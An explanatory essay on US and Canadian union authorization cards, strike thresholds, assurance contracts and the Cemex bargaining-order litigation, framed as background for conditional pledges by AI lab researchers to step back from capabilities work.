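# Union cards, strike votes and strike funds as models for conditional pledges by AI lab staff

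## Why workers make their action depend on how many others act

A labor union is an organization of workers that bargains with an employer on their behalf. Much of its power comes from its members' ability to stop work together, but stopping work is risky when few others join. Unions therefore try to find out how many people will take part before anyone has to act, and to reduce the loss for those who do. In the United States, they use three tools to do this. An authorization card is a signed and dated statement that a worker wants a named union to represent them. A strike authorization vote permits union leaders to call a strike but does not start one. A strike fund is money a union saves to pay workers while they are on strike. These tools interest some staff at AI companies who have no union, worry about the speed of the work and doubt that one person's refusal would change it. *Could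 frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a proposal from May 2026, would have researchers promise to step away from work on AI capabilities if enough of their peers promise the same.

A worker in a company of 100 people might join a walkout of 60 colleagues but not a walkout of six. The grievance is the same, but the employer can dismiss six people and carry on, while it can hardly run the company without 60. Sixty is this worker's threshold, the number or share of people who must commit before a commitment takes effect. When a threshold is a share, the number of people it requires depends on the eligible group, meaning the people the share is calculated from. Sixty percent of all staff is 60 people here, but if only half the staff vote, 60 percent of voters is 30, which may be too few for this worker.

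An assurance contract is a promise to act or pay that takes effect only if enough others make the same promise. A worker's promise to walk out if 60 colleagues promise the same is a conditional pledge. Commerce has many similar arrangements. Lee (2012), in *Gaining Assurances*, groups federal deposit insurance with the discount website Groupon, because both promise people their money back under a condition that depends on what others do. Such guarantees change what people stand to lose, while the more usual approach tries to change what they expect of each other. Nobody can give back a lost job the way a website refunds money, so organizers collect and count the promises before anyone walks out.

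### What a condition is worth

If a worker gains *b* when the walkout reaches its threshold, loses *c* when it falls short, and puts the chance of success at *p*, then walking out unconditionally is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is positive only if *p* exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*).

Suppose a successful walkout is worth $3,000 to the worker, after subtracting the pay lost while out, and a failed one costs $12,000, mostly through the risk of dismissal. Walking out is then worthwhile only if *p*, the chance of success, exceeds 12,000/15,000, or 80 percent. At even odds, the worker loses an average of $4,500. Now suppose the worker can sign a conditional pledge instead. If too few people sign, nobody walks out, and the worker bears only the risk of having signed, such as a manager seeing the list. If that risk is valued at $300, signing is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 300/3,300, about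 9 percent, and at even odds it is worth an average of $1,350.

This arithmetic assumes that everyone who signs then walks out. The share who do is the follow-through rate. If 60 people sign and only 45 walk out, the worker has joined the kind of undersized walkout that the condition was meant to prevent, and loses $12,000. Once 60 people have signed, walking out pays only if the chance *q* that enough of them keep their word exceeds 80 percent, the same figure as before. The worker still needs to be just as confident, but about whether colleagues who have promised to walk out will do so, rather than whether colleagues will join.

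### Fear of acting alone and free riding

A raise that 60 people win by walking out usually also goes to the 40 who stayed at their desks, although the comparison so far also assumes that those who stay get nothing. People may therefore hold back because they want to act but fear acting alone, or because they would rather their colleagues acted for them, which economists call free riding.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates the two, following earlier work by Sen and Schmidtz, with the case of a town that must raise a dike to six feet before a flood. A lower dike is useless. One resident's payoffs look like this under three rules the mayor might announce:

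| Rule | Resident joins, others do not | Resident joins, others join | Resident stays home, others join |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | −100 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people gather | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone joins | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Under the middle rule, residents no longer risk wasting effort on a dike that will not hold. This assurance contract is enough for a town Tabarrok imagines, where residents would never knowingly free ride but do not know this about one another. Without the condition, each might stay home for fear of working in vain. The same contract does little for a town of purely self-interested people, because staying home still yields 950 while joining yields 900. If the contract requires everyone to join, no one can get the 950, but a single holdout floods the town. If signing takes even a little effort, such as walking to the town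 hall, anyone who expects the contract to fail stays home, which makes failure more likely. Tabarrok's remedy is to pay the signers when too few people sign.

Most walkouts need more than one worker but not everyone. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, modeled a group in which each member either makes a fixed contribution or does not, and the group gets the good if enough people contribute. If too few do, contributors lose their money in one version of the model and get it back in the other. Both versions have an equilibrium, a set of choices that nobody would gain by changing alone, in which exactly the necessary number contribute. There are also equilibria in which people contribute with some probability. Each of these without a refund has a counterpart with a refund, in which the expected number of contributors is higher. This supports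 making action conditional, because a condition, like a refund, draws in people who fear a wasted contribution.

The refund version has additional equilibria. For example, a drive that needs 60 signatures can stall at 40, because the 40 lose nothing by leaving their names on the list and a 41st signature would change nothing. A refund also doesn't help with someone who expects the others to reach 60 without them. That person's contribution brings about the benefit only if exactly 59 others join, and if 60 or more do, they give up the contribution and gain nothing by it.

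In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) study the version without refunds, in which joining is worthwhile only if the chance of being the deciding person exceeds the cost as a fraction of the benefit. In a walkout that needs 60 of 100 people, all with the same probability of joining, their formula puts that chance at no more than about 8 percent, whatever the probability is. A worker who cared only about their own payoff would therefore not join if the cost exceeded about 8 percent of the benefit. The problem worsens if the group grows while the threshold stays fixed. In one of Nöldeke and Peña's examples, the group needs six contributors and contributing costs a fifth of the benefit. Once that group has more than 22 members, the only equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike is the one where nobody contributes.

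Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, reached a much more hopeful result by letting people choose how much to give. Neighbors contribute toward a streetlight, and everyone gets their money back if the total falls short. Suppose the light costs 1 and each of two neighbors values it at 0.6. If both offer nothing, neither gains by offering more alone, since neither would pay 1 for something worth 0.6. But neither would sensibly offer more than 0.6, so each can work out that they must offer at least 0.4 to get the light, and that a smaller offer can never help. Once Bagnoli and Lipman rule out such pointless offers, the only equilibria left are those in which the light goes up. Neither neighbor can gain by free riding in these equilibria, because the offers add up to exactly 1 and reducing either one would lose the light.

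Bagnoli and Lipman's proof assumes that everyone knows what the shared good is worth to everyone else, and they warn that people may give too little without that knowledge. Workers considering a walkout know rather little about each other's stakes. They also cannot choose how much to contribute, since each can only join or stay out. Their position is closer to Palfrey and Rosenthal's model, in which a threshold with a refund deals with the fear of contributing in vain but leaves much of the free riding.

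Experiments on refunds have had mixed results. In three laboratory replications, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, compared a money-back guarantee with a rule that enforced contributions whenever the effort succeeded. The guarantee did no better than having neither, while the enforcement rule raised contributions significantly. They suspected that the guarantee undermines itself because people who think it will work expect others to give, and then see no need to give themselves. Their data on expectations only partly supported this. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, found that thresholds imposed from outside were ineffective at best and often counterproductive, across a range of refund rates. But when List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*,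 varied a real fundraising appeal to 3,000 households, promising a refund raised donations. This may be because people who give to a university campaign already want it to succeed and mainly worry about their money being wasted, which a refund addresses. Workers with a shared grievance may be more like those donors than like strangers in a laboratory, though the donors were not risking their jobs.

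### When larger numbers keep people at home

Many recent models of protest assume that everyone is like the worker who will join 60 others but not six, and becomes more willing to act as more people do. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Protests as Strategic Games*, using students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology before the pro-democracy march of July 1, 2016. A week before the march, they asked students whether they planned to go and what share of the other students in the study they thought were planning to. About 17 percent planned to go or thought it more likely than not. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students that figure and reminded them of their own guess. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone, and 1,234 students completed all three rounds of the survey.

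Students who had guessed too low learned that the march was more popular than they had thought. Compared with similar students who did not get the figure, they expected turnout among their fellow students to be about 4.5 percentage points higher, and their own attendance was 2.1 points lower. For students who had guessed too high, the figure lowered expected turnout by about 9.5 points and raised attendance by 6.4 points. In both groups, students were less likely to go when they expected more of their fellow students to go.

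These percentages work out to only 37 marchers in all. Among the low guessers, 8 of the 585 students given the figure marched, compared with 10 of the 288 not given it. Among the high guessers, 18 of the 248 given the figure marched, compared with 1 of the 113 not given it. The rise among high guessers is the firmer finding, and the fall among low guessers passes only a loose statistical test. Attendance was also self-reported, although Cantoni and colleagues checked that these students would answer frankly about several sensitive political opinions.

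Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why students were less likely to march when they expected more people to turn out. If a march needs some minimum turnout to be effective, each extra person matters less once that turnout looks safe. The students also believed that a bigger march was more likely to provoke a government crackdown. And marching in a small crowd shows a person's convictions more clearly than marching in a large one. It is uncertain how far these explanations apply to a workplace. The July 1 march was an annual event that the authorities largely tolerated, and Cantoni and colleagues expect high turnout to encourage people to join one-off protests that will either win or be crushed. A walkout over a single dispute looks more like a one-off protest, and the risk of dismissal probably falls as more people join.

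The Hong Kong result has also appeared elsewhere. *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, by Hensel, Hermle and colleagues, reports an experiment with a major European party in which canvassers did less canvassing after learning that their peers planned to do more than they had thought. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, by Hager, Hensel and colleagues, found that a larger turnout on their own side made right-leaning supporters less willing to protest but left-leaning supporters more willing. Organizers of a pledge therefore can't assume that a rising count will recruit people. Before the count reaches the threshold, it may well reassure them that enough others will act, and someone who hears that 80 colleagues have signed when only 60 were needed has a reason to stay at their desk.

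The march also shows that many people who plan to act do not. About 17 percent of the students planned to go and 3 percent said they went, so even if every marcher had planned to go, fewer than one in five of the planners followed through. A plan stated in a survey is weaker than a promise to colleagues. Turnout may also have suffered because news came that morning that the bookseller expected to lead the march would stay away, fearing for his safety, though a walkout can also lose its leader at the last minute.

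### Four questions for each instrument

Cards, strike votes and strike funds each deal with some of these difficulties and leave others alone. Four questions make them comparable with one another and with a pledge:

1. Does it take effect only at a threshold? Without one, the worker in the example is back to needing 80 percent confidence that enough colleagues will join.
2. What does a signer lose if the count falls short? The example put this at $300, but it depends on who sees the names and what they can do with them.
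3. What binds the signer afterwards? A full list of signatures protects nobody if the signers can quietly stay at work.
4. Who verifies the count? A worker who cannot trust the number 60 has to guess at it, and organizers and employers both have reasons to shade it.

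## Authorization cards and recognition by majority

By the end of November 2018, at least 207 of 366 concrete-truck drivers for the building-materials company Cemex in Southern California and Las Vegas had signed authorization cards for the Teamsters union. The union lost the election that followed by 179 votes to 166. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections at most private US employers and rules on complaints of illegal conduct, ordered Cemex to bargain with the union anyway. Its ruling, *Board Decision CEMEX Construction Materials* (2023), relied on the cards as the best evidence of what the drivers had wanted. The ruling also made such orders easier for other unions to get, but courts and a new board majority have since put that change in doubt.

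### From signature to demand

The drivers signed a short card that named Cemex and authorized the Teamsters, or one of the union's locals, to represent them in negotiations for better wages, hours and working conditions. It had spaces for the driver's details and signature, and ended with the line "This is not a dues deduction card." A card also needs a date, so that the board can tell whether the support is recent. Since 2015, the board's staff have also accepted electronic signatures.

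The union can ask the board for an election once 30 percent of the proposed bargaining unit, the group of employees it seeks to represent, have signed cards. These signatures are called the showing of interest. The National Labor Relations Act, which the board enforces, requires only that a "substantial number" of employees want representation. The board set the 30 percent threshold itself, and it saves the board from running elections that few workers want. A board agent checks the cards against the employer's list of staff, and the employer has no right to contest the result.

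Employers and unions often disagree about who belongs in the unit, which can matter as much as the number of signatures. In a unit of 100 workers, 60 cards are a majority. If the board adds another 100 workers at a second site, the same cards amount to 30 percent, which is just enough for an election but no longer a majority.

With some cards, the signer requests only an election. These count toward the 30 percent but don't prove majority support, because a worker can want a vote without wanting the union. A card like the Teamsters' serves both purposes, so signers may be misled if an organizer presents it as just a way to get a vote. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), the Supreme Court held that clear wording binds the signer unless the person collecting the card deliberately tells them to disregard it. The justices rejected the idea that employees are generally "too unsophisticated to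 be bound by what they sign." Cemex argued that cards are inherently unreliable and that some union agents had misdescribed the Teamsters' cards, but the NLRB found no sign that anyone had told drivers to ignore the wording.

A union with cards from more than half the unit can ask the employer to recognize it without an election. If the employer agrees, the two sides can have a neutral person count the cards, a procedure called card check. Federal law forbids an employer to recognize a union that lacks majority support. The board may also order an employer that agrees to a count and then changes its mind to bargain, as it did in *Snow & Sons* (1961) after an employer agreed to bargain, had a third party check the signatures, and then insisted on an election.

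Some unions with a majority still prefer an election because, for a year after the union wins, nobody can challenge its majority and rival unions may not picket to replace it. A card count does not bring these advantages. The Teamsters filed for an election at Cemex on December 3, 2018, and the company declined to recognize them without one.

### When a majority binds an employer who refuses

The law on such refusals has changed several times. In *Joy Silk Mills* (1949), the board held that an employer could insist on an election only if it honestly doubted that the union had a majority. An employer that was stalling to wear down the union's support had to bargain. The board therefore had to work out what an employer had been thinking months or years earlier. When the Supreme Court heard *Gissel*, the board's attorney told the justices that the board had virtually abandoned the test.

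*Gissel* shifted the focus from the employer's motives to the damage it had done. Under that decision, the board can issue a bargaining order, which requires an employer to bargain with a union that has not won an election, if three conditions hold. The union must have had a majority at some point. The employer must have broken the law in ways that tend to undermine that majority and spoil an election. And ordinary remedies, such as reinstating dismissed workers and posting a notice, must have only a slight chance of making a fair election possible. Relying on the cards then protects the workers' choice better than holding another vote.

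*Gissel* left open what happens when an employer refuses to recognize a union with majority support but otherwise obeys the law. The board decided in *Linden Lumber* (1971) that such an employer does not have to bargain, and that it is up to the union to ask for an election. The Supreme Court upheld the decision five to four in 1974. It called the board's rule a permissible reading of the statute, which left the board free to adopt a different one later.

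For about 50 years, a majority of cards bound an unwilling employer only if the employer had broken the law badly enough to make a fair vote unlikely. Delay made this hard to prove, because managers and workers leave while a case drags on, and the employer can argue that a fair vote has become possible. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., requires the board to judge the workplace as it is when the board issues a bargaining order. In 2006, the court refused to enforce one such order because the board had not considered changes over the previous five years. The board sometimes accepted a second election, even a flawed one, rather than spend more years defending a bargaining order.

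The NLRB meant its *Cemex* ruling to remove this reward for delay. An employer that receives a demand from a union with a majority must now either recognize the union or promptly ask the board for an election, unless the union has already asked for one. An employer that does neither has broken the law. If an employer gets an election and then breaks the law seriously enough for the board to throw out the result, it must bargain without a second vote. The duty to bargain dates from the union's original demand.

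| Rule | Employer refuses but otherwise obeys the law | Employer breaks the law before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| *Joy Silk* (1949) | Must bargain unless it honestly doubts the union's majority | Usually must bargain, since the illegal conduct suggests bad faith |
| *Gissel* (1969) and *Linden Lumber* (1971) | Need not bargain, and the union must ask for an election | Must bargain if a fair second election is unlikely |
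| *Cemex* (2023) | Must bargain unless it or the union promptly asks for an election | Must bargain if the conduct is serious enough to cancel the election |

The last column shows the bigger change. The board cancels an election over almost any illegal conduct that might have affected the result, so a union has much less to prove under *Cemex* than under *Gissel*. In other respects the ruling is more cautious than it may look. As OnLabor's *Cemex Is a Big Change, But It's Not Joy Silk* points out, it moves the burden of asking for an election from the union to the employer, but an employer who follows the law can still have one, whatever its motives.

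The drivers' case would have met either test. The NLRB counted more than 20 instances of illegal or otherwise objectionable conduct before the vote. A foreman told drivers the company would close and take its trucks to another state if the union came in. After the vote, Cemex fired Ornelas, a driver and prominent union supporter who had taken careful notes at the company's campaign meetings. The board found that this record justified a bargaining order under *Gissel* and announced its new standard in the same decision.

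One board member, Marvin Kaplan, agreed that the election result could not stand but opposed the bargaining order, partly because the workforce had changed so much since the vote. Cemex reported that by November 2022, 197 of the unit's 397 workers had not been there for the election, so about half the people the union would represent had no say in choosing it. The board's majority replied that the remaining workers would tell newcomers what had happened, and that newcomers could later vote the union out. It also did not want employers to gain by dragging out a case. Both sides have a point, and they disagree because a signature from one date is being treated as the choice of a workforce that keeps changing.

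### The law in December 2026

On March 6, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit rejected the new standard by two votes to one, the standard's first major defeat. The board had used *Cemex* to order Brown-Forman, which owns the distillery that makes Woodford Reserve whiskey, to bargain with a Teamsters affiliate that had lost an election. According to Bloomberg Government's *Sixth Circuit Dumps NLRB’s Cemex Ruling to Police Elections*, the decision also weakens the board's power to set national policy through rulings in individual cases. The union side wanted the full court to rehear the case. *Biz Defends 6th Circ. Ruling Limiting NLRB Policy Powers* (Campbell, 2026) reported in June that Brown-Forman was urging the court not to.

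The Sixth Circuit covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but its ruling may affect cases well beyond those states. Federal law lets an employer appeal a board order in any circuit where it does business, so a national company with operations in Ohio can try to bring its case to the Sixth Circuit.

On April 21, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit enforced the order against Cemex without endorsing the new standard, contrary to some law-firm notes. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board’s Cemex Doctrine Ignored in Ninth Circuit Review* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that they did not decide whether the new standard applied to earlier conduct "[b]ecause we affirm the bargaining order under Gissel." The Ninth Circuit's amended decision of July 1, *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. National Labor Relations Board* (2026), is not a precedent for other cases, and one of the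 three judges dissented.

Cemex then asked the Supreme Court to put the order on hold and hear the case. The Court refused the hold on September 4, according to its *Order List* (2026), and declined to hear the case in October, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case*. The bargaining order therefore remains in place, but the Court has not ruled on the new standard. By October, nearly eight years had passed since a majority of the drivers signed cards.

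The board itself may soon abandon the standard. In March 2026, when it had three members, it declined to overturn *Cemex* in a case about St. John's College but relaxed one part of the ruling. The ruling, from 2023, had given employers about two weeks to ask for an election, and the board held that this was not an enforceable deadline, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cemex Imposes No Deadline on Election Petitions, NLRB Rules* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026) explains that the board has by custom reversed its precedents only with at least three votes. The board gained a third Republican on August 7, when the Senate confirmed James Macy and gave the Democrat David Prouty a second term.

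Later that month the board's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, listed *Cemex* among the precedents she wants it to reconsider, according to the law firm Blank Rome (2026). *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026) tells the board's regional offices to keep applying existing law until the board acts. The enlarged majority reversed its first precedent on September 23, but that case concerned discipline for misconduct during protected activity (Littler, *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct*, 2026).

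As of early December 2026, the board does not appear to have overruled *Cemex*. A union can still invoke it, but a case begun now could easily outlast the rule. *Gissel* is more secure because it is a Supreme Court decision, which the board cannot overrule.

### What a signer has promised

Someone who signs a card like the Teamsters' only agrees to let the union represent them. The card doesn't commit them to strike or pay dues, and they can still vote against the union in the secret-ballot election, as some signers do. They owe dues only later, if they join the union or if its contract with the employer requires payment, a requirement some states forbid. But some unions print a membership application or dues authorization on the same form, so signers need to read the whole form.

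A signer can also withdraw their card. The board has generally counted a withdrawal if the signer tells the union before the union demands recognition. A later withdrawal usually doesn't reduce the majority the union relied on, though the signer can still vote no if there is an election. The board disregards withdrawals that an employer obtained through illegal pressure, since otherwise employers could use threats to undo a majority.

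US law sets no fixed expiry date for these cards. The board's staff generally want signatures from the past year to support a request for an election, because an old card is weak evidence of what someone wants now. But a majority that was current when the union made its demand can keep its legal effect for much longer. At Cemex, cards from 2018, including those of drivers who had left, still supported a bargaining order in 2026.

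A recognized union represents everyone in the unit, including workers who never signed a card. These workers get the same contract as those who signed, and can free ride on them.

### Thresholds in Canada and at US airlines

Several Canadian provinces let a union win recognition on cards alone, even if the employer objects. Since 2022, British Columbia's labor board has certified a union without a vote if at least 55 percent of the unit has signed cards, and it holds a vote if between 45 and 55 percent has signed. Quebec certifies a union that has signed up more than half the unit, and Manitoba restored card check in 2024. Alberta requires a vote, as does Ontario outside the construction industry.

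Without a ballot, workers can't later correct a careless or pressured signature, so the card has to be better evidence of support. Quebec deals with this partly by requiring each signer to have paid at least two dollars in union dues during the previous 12 months. The amount is too small to keep anyone out of a union, but having to pay it makes it harder to sign carelessly.

US airline and railroad workers need signed cards from a much larger share of their coworkers before they can vote. They come under a separate statute, the Railway Labor Act, and a separate agency, the National Mediation Board. At least 50 percent of the workers in a craft, such as an airline's flight attendants, must sign cards before the agency will hold an election. Congress set this figure in 2012, and until then 35 percent was enough for workers who had no union. The agency does not accept cards more than a year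 old.

| System | Cards needed for an election | Cards enough without an election | Votes needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most private US employers | 30% | More than 50%, if the employer agrees or the board orders it to bargain | Majority of votes cast |
| US airlines and railroads | 50% | None, unless the employer agrees | Majority of votes cast (before 2010, majority of all eligible workers) |
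| British Columbia | 45% | 55% | Majority of votes cast |

Since 2010, an airline union has needed a majority of the votes cast rather than of all eligible workers, so a win no longer shows that most eligible workers voted for the union. Suppose an airline has 1,000 flight attendants, of whom 480 vote for a union, 20 vote against and 500 do not vote. Under the old rule the union would have lost, because it needed 501 votes and not voting had the same effect as voting against. Under the current rule it wins, and it would also win by 101 to 99, with the votes of about a tenth of the workforce.

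The old rule was hard on unions, since people fail to vote for many reasons besides opposition, and it gave airlines a motive to keep turnout low. But a union win under it proved that more than half the workforce had voted yes. That is far more useful to someone who would walk out only if 60 of 100 colleagues did too than the result of a ballot in which 30 people voted. The 50 percent showing of interest now provides some of the same information, though it comes earlier and reflects a weaker commitment.

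### How far the card is an assurance contract

The law, not the Teamsters' card, makes the effect of a signature depend on how many others sign. With cards from 20 percent of the unit, the union can't get an election and the employer can't legally recognize it, so the signatures have no formal effect. At 30 percent, the workers get a vote. In British Columbia, 55 percent brings recognition without a vote, which makes the card there close to a true assurance contract. In most of the US private sector, passing 50 percent guarantees much less, because the employer can still insist on an election and campaign against the union.

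If the drive falls short, a signer has lost no pay and owes no dues, but a manager may still learn who signed. That risk depends on who can see the cards. At Cemex, managers questioned drivers about the union and watched them at one plant, so keeping the cards private would not have hidden everyone's views. Ornelas lost her job six months after the union lost the election. In 2023, almost four years after her dismissal, the board ordered the company to reinstate her with back pay. She had been one of the campaign's most visible supporters, and a worwho only signs a card probably runs a smaller risk. But a union drive needs a few people like her before it can collect many signatures, and they are exposed long before there are enough signatures to protect them.

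Signing a card does little to commit a worker to supporting the union later. At Cemex, at least 41 of the 207 signers did not vote for the union, even if every vote for it came from a signer. A union can allow for such losses by collecting more cards than it needs. A worker whose colleagues drop out at this stage loses an election, but one whose colleagues drop out of a walkout could lose their job.

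The card's greatest strength is that someone outside the union can verify the count. A government agent checks the names against a staff list to confirm the 30 percent, and in a voluntary card check a neutral person can do the same. When Cemex fought the bargaining order, a judge found all 207 signatures valid, and the company did not challenge that finding before the board. A group without a union or an agency behind it would have to find someone whom both its cautious and its committed members trust to check the signatures. Even with a perfect count, the group would know only how many people had signed. The drivers' cards were good evidence that a majority wanted the Teamsters to bargain for them, but nobody had asked them whether they would stop work.

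## How many card signers go on to vote for the union

At least 41 of the 207 Cemex drivers who signed cards did not vote for the Teamsters, and unions often lose that large a share of signers. In the early 1970s, law professors Julius Getman and Stephen Goldberg and psychologist Jeanne Herman followed workers through 31 NLRB elections. They found that 72 percent of card signers voted for the union and 79 percent of non-signers voted against it.

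Peck's (1977) review of their 1976 book, in *NLRB Election Law*, describes how they got these figures. Interviewers spoke to more than 1,200 workers in five states, an average of 11 days before the vote. They asked workers whether they had signed a card and how they planned to vote, then returned right after the election to ask how they had voted. The ballots were secret, so the votes are self-reported. The answers about cards were fairly honest. Union records confirmed the answers of 85 percent of the workers who said they had signed and 89 percent of those who said they hadn't.

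The researchers wanted to test the NLRB's rules on campaigning, so they picked employers they expected to fight the union hard and perhaps illegally. Unions won only 8 of these 31 elections, while they were winning about half of all NLRB elections at the time. Signers in an ordinary drive of that period were probably somewhat more likely to vote for the union.

Suppose 100 workers all vote and behave like those in the study. If 50 have signed cards, the union gets 36 votes from them and 10 or 11 from the rest, and loses. It needs about 57 cards to tie, and 65 cards bring it about 54 votes. Thirty years later, an official of the machinists' union gave nearly the same numbers from experience. *Undermining the Right to Organize* (Mehta and Theodore, 2005) quotes him as saying that his union files for an election when 65 percent have signed, expects support to fall to 55 percent in the roughly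 six weeks before the vote, and should really wait for 75 percent.

### Card majorities and election results

In 1962, the NLRB's chairman told the American Bar Association how often unions won elections at different levels of card support. Unions with cards from 30 to 50 percent of the workers won 19 percent of their elections. Those with 50 to 70 percent won 48 percent, and those with more than 70 percent won 74 percent. In 1984, the law professor Laura Cooper found that a union did not have an even chance of winning until about 62 percent of the bargaining unit had signed.

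In *National Labor Relations Board, Petitioner, v. S. S. Logan Packing Company* (1967), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit cited the chairman's tally when it refused to make a West Virginia meat company bargain with a union that had cards from 43 of 80 workers. The court concluded that "close card majorities prove nothing." That is about right as a forecast, since a union with cards from 54 percent of workers had a roughly even chance of winning an election. But the court was also asking whether the workers had wanted the union when they signed, and the result of a vote held after weeks of campaigning is much weaker evidence of that. Two years later, the Supreme Court gave cards more weight in *Gissel*.

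Win rates also leave out drives that collapse before a vote. Mehta and Theodore, whose study had pro-union funding, surveyed 62 drives that began in the Chicago area in 2002. In 91 percent of them, at least half the workers had signed a card or petition by the time the union filed for an election. Of the 179 election petitions filed in the area that year, only 124 led to a vote. Unions won 45 percent of those votes, or 31 percent of all the petitions filed. Unions withdrew all but one of the other 55 petitions because they no longer expected to win.

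Unions now do much better in the elections that take place. The NLRB's *Election Report for Cases Closed* (2026) covers 116 elections requested by unions or workers in cases that closed in June 2026. Unions won 76.5 percent of them, and 57 percent of all eligible workers, including nonvoters in the total, voted for a union. Card signers may have become more likely to vote for the union, but unions may instead have become choosier about where they file. Farber, an economist who modeled elections from 1952 to 1998, concluded that unions' choice of targets, together with statistical effects, could largely explain how win rates varied with the size of the unit. A rising win rate is therefore poor evidence that a larger share of card signers go on to vote for the union.

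### Signatures that never meant a vote

Some people sign because refusing is awkward. The Fourth Circuit considered it well known that many people will sign a petition and later sign an opposing one, both times out of concern for the person asking. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, also admitted in a 1961 organizing guide that workers sometimes sign cards to "get the union off my back."

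Others sign because they want an election and have not decided how to vote in it. The Second Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board, Petitioner, v. S. E. Nichols Company* (1967) concerns a discount store in Elmira, New York, where the board counted valid cards from 48 of 93 workers. One saleswoman testified that an organizer had told her there would be a voting booth at the front of the store. The judges threw out at least three cards because the signers had believed the union could not come in without an election, which left at most 45 cards, less than a majority.

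The 31-election study gives some idea of how common such signatures are. People who signed only to be polite, and always meant to vote no, should mostly have told the interviewers they would vote no. But 13 percent of voters voted against their stated intention, and about three quarters of these switched to the company's side, so roughly 10 percent of all voters said they would vote for the union and then voted against it. Another 4 percent were undecided and then voted against it.

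If half the voters had signed cards, the 28 percent of signers who did not support the union would be 14 percent of all voters. Late changes of mind could therefore account for nearly all the loss, though they probably account for less, because some of the people who changed sides had never signed a card. Still, the figures fit the researchers' conclusion that a card reliably shows what someone wants on the day they sign it.

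An earlier pilot supports the same conclusion. *The National Labor Relations Board Voting Study* (Getman, Goldberg and Herman, 1972) covered only 110 voters in two elections that unions lost badly, one at a discount chain and one at a Chicago manufacturer. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the correlation between signing a card and voting for the union was 0.75 at the discount chain and 0.53 at the manufacturer. At the discount chain, having signed a card predicted a worker's vote better than what the worker told interviewers, while at the manufacturer the stated intention predicted it better. Of the 20 people interviewed who changed sides, 19 abandoned the union.

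### What the employer's campaign changes

Most signers hear the employer's case only after they have signed. In most of the 31 elections where the researchers could tell, the company learned of the card drive too late to respond. The company's campaign, and threats in particular, would be a natural explanation for the later losses.

The researchers thought the evidence did not support this. Goldberg, Getman and Brett (formerly Herman) restated their case to critics in 1981 in *Union Representation Elections*. Ninety percent of the workers had a firm intention when first interviewed, and 87 percent of those voted accordingly. The employer broke the law in 22 of the 31 elections, and in nine of them seriously enough to justify a bargaining order. Yet unions did not lose significantly more support in elections where the employer made illegal threats or promises. In eight elections, employers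 had fired union supporters during the card drive, but signers there were no more likely to switch sides than signers elsewhere.

The researchers explained that union supporters already expected the employer to use its power, so they took a threat as confirmation that they needed protection and distrusted a sudden promise. Most workers also did not follow the arguments closely, and remembered only about three of the company's campaign points. The researchers recommended that the NLRB stop policing what employers and unions say in campaigns and make the penalties for firing union supporters much heavier.

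This compares illegal campaigns with legal ones. Nearly every employer in the study campaigned vigorously, so there was little evidence of how signers vote when the employer stays quiet. Peck also objected that eleven days before the vote is late to measure what people thought before the campaign, since the unions had by then held about half their meetings. Workers at companies known for fighting unions may also have given in to fear before any interviewer arrived, and would then appear in the data as people who had never wanted a union.

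The economist William Dickens reanalyzed the same interviews in 1983 and reached a different conclusion. Mehta and Theodore report that he found the average worker was over 15 percent less likely to vote for the union when the employer had threatened or acted against its supporters. An effect of that size is easy to miss in a sample of 31 elections, even though it is large enough to decide many of them. In the original study, voters who switched sides or had been undecided determined the result in nine elections.

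Unions in Chicago won 73 percent of the drives in which the employer used five or fewer of the 30 tactics on the survey's list, and 17 percent of those in which it used 11 or more. Part of this gap may exist because employers try harder where they think they can win. Mehta and Theodore call threats to close or move the business among the most effective tactics, but unions won 43 percent of the drives with such threats, compared with 45 percent of all drives. They won 38 percent of the drives in which the employer promised better wages. With only 62 drives, these small differences don't mean much, but they give little reason to think that threats work better than promises.

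A machinists' representative in Chicago described how promises sway people who are tired of the conflict. They tell themselves that the boss has let them down before, "but maybe he's seen the light." A signer who thinks this way has not been dishonest, and may even believe that signing the card worked because it got management's attention.

The best-known evidence on threats comes from a national survey published in 2000 by Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labor researcher at Cornell University. In it, 51 percent of employers threatened to close all or part of the plant, and 25 percent fired workers. After union wins, about 3 percent carried out their threats to close. Employer groups object that she relies heavily on what union organizers remember, and organizers who have lost a drive have a reason to blame the employer.

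In a later study for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to unions, Bronfenbrenner compared her survey with the NLRB's files. EPI reports that threats, firings, interrogation and surveillance were among the most common allegations in both. The files are not fully independent evidence, because unions bring most of the charges against employers. But they do give dates, and 23 percent of the charges concerned conduct from before the union asked for an election, which supports Peck's suspicion that pressure starts early. Neither the frequency nor the timing of these tactics shows how many votes they change.

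### Delay and turnover

In 1957, more than 800 of the 1,100 workers at the R. L. Polk company in Cincinnati had signed cards for the office workers' union, now called OPEIU. On May 17 the union asked for an election, and a week later a rival union entered the contest. When the workers voted on October 22, the first union got 380 votes, the rival got 40, and 458 workers voted for no union, according to the first union's newspaper (OPEIU, 1957). Fewer than half the signers can have voted for the union whose card they signed.

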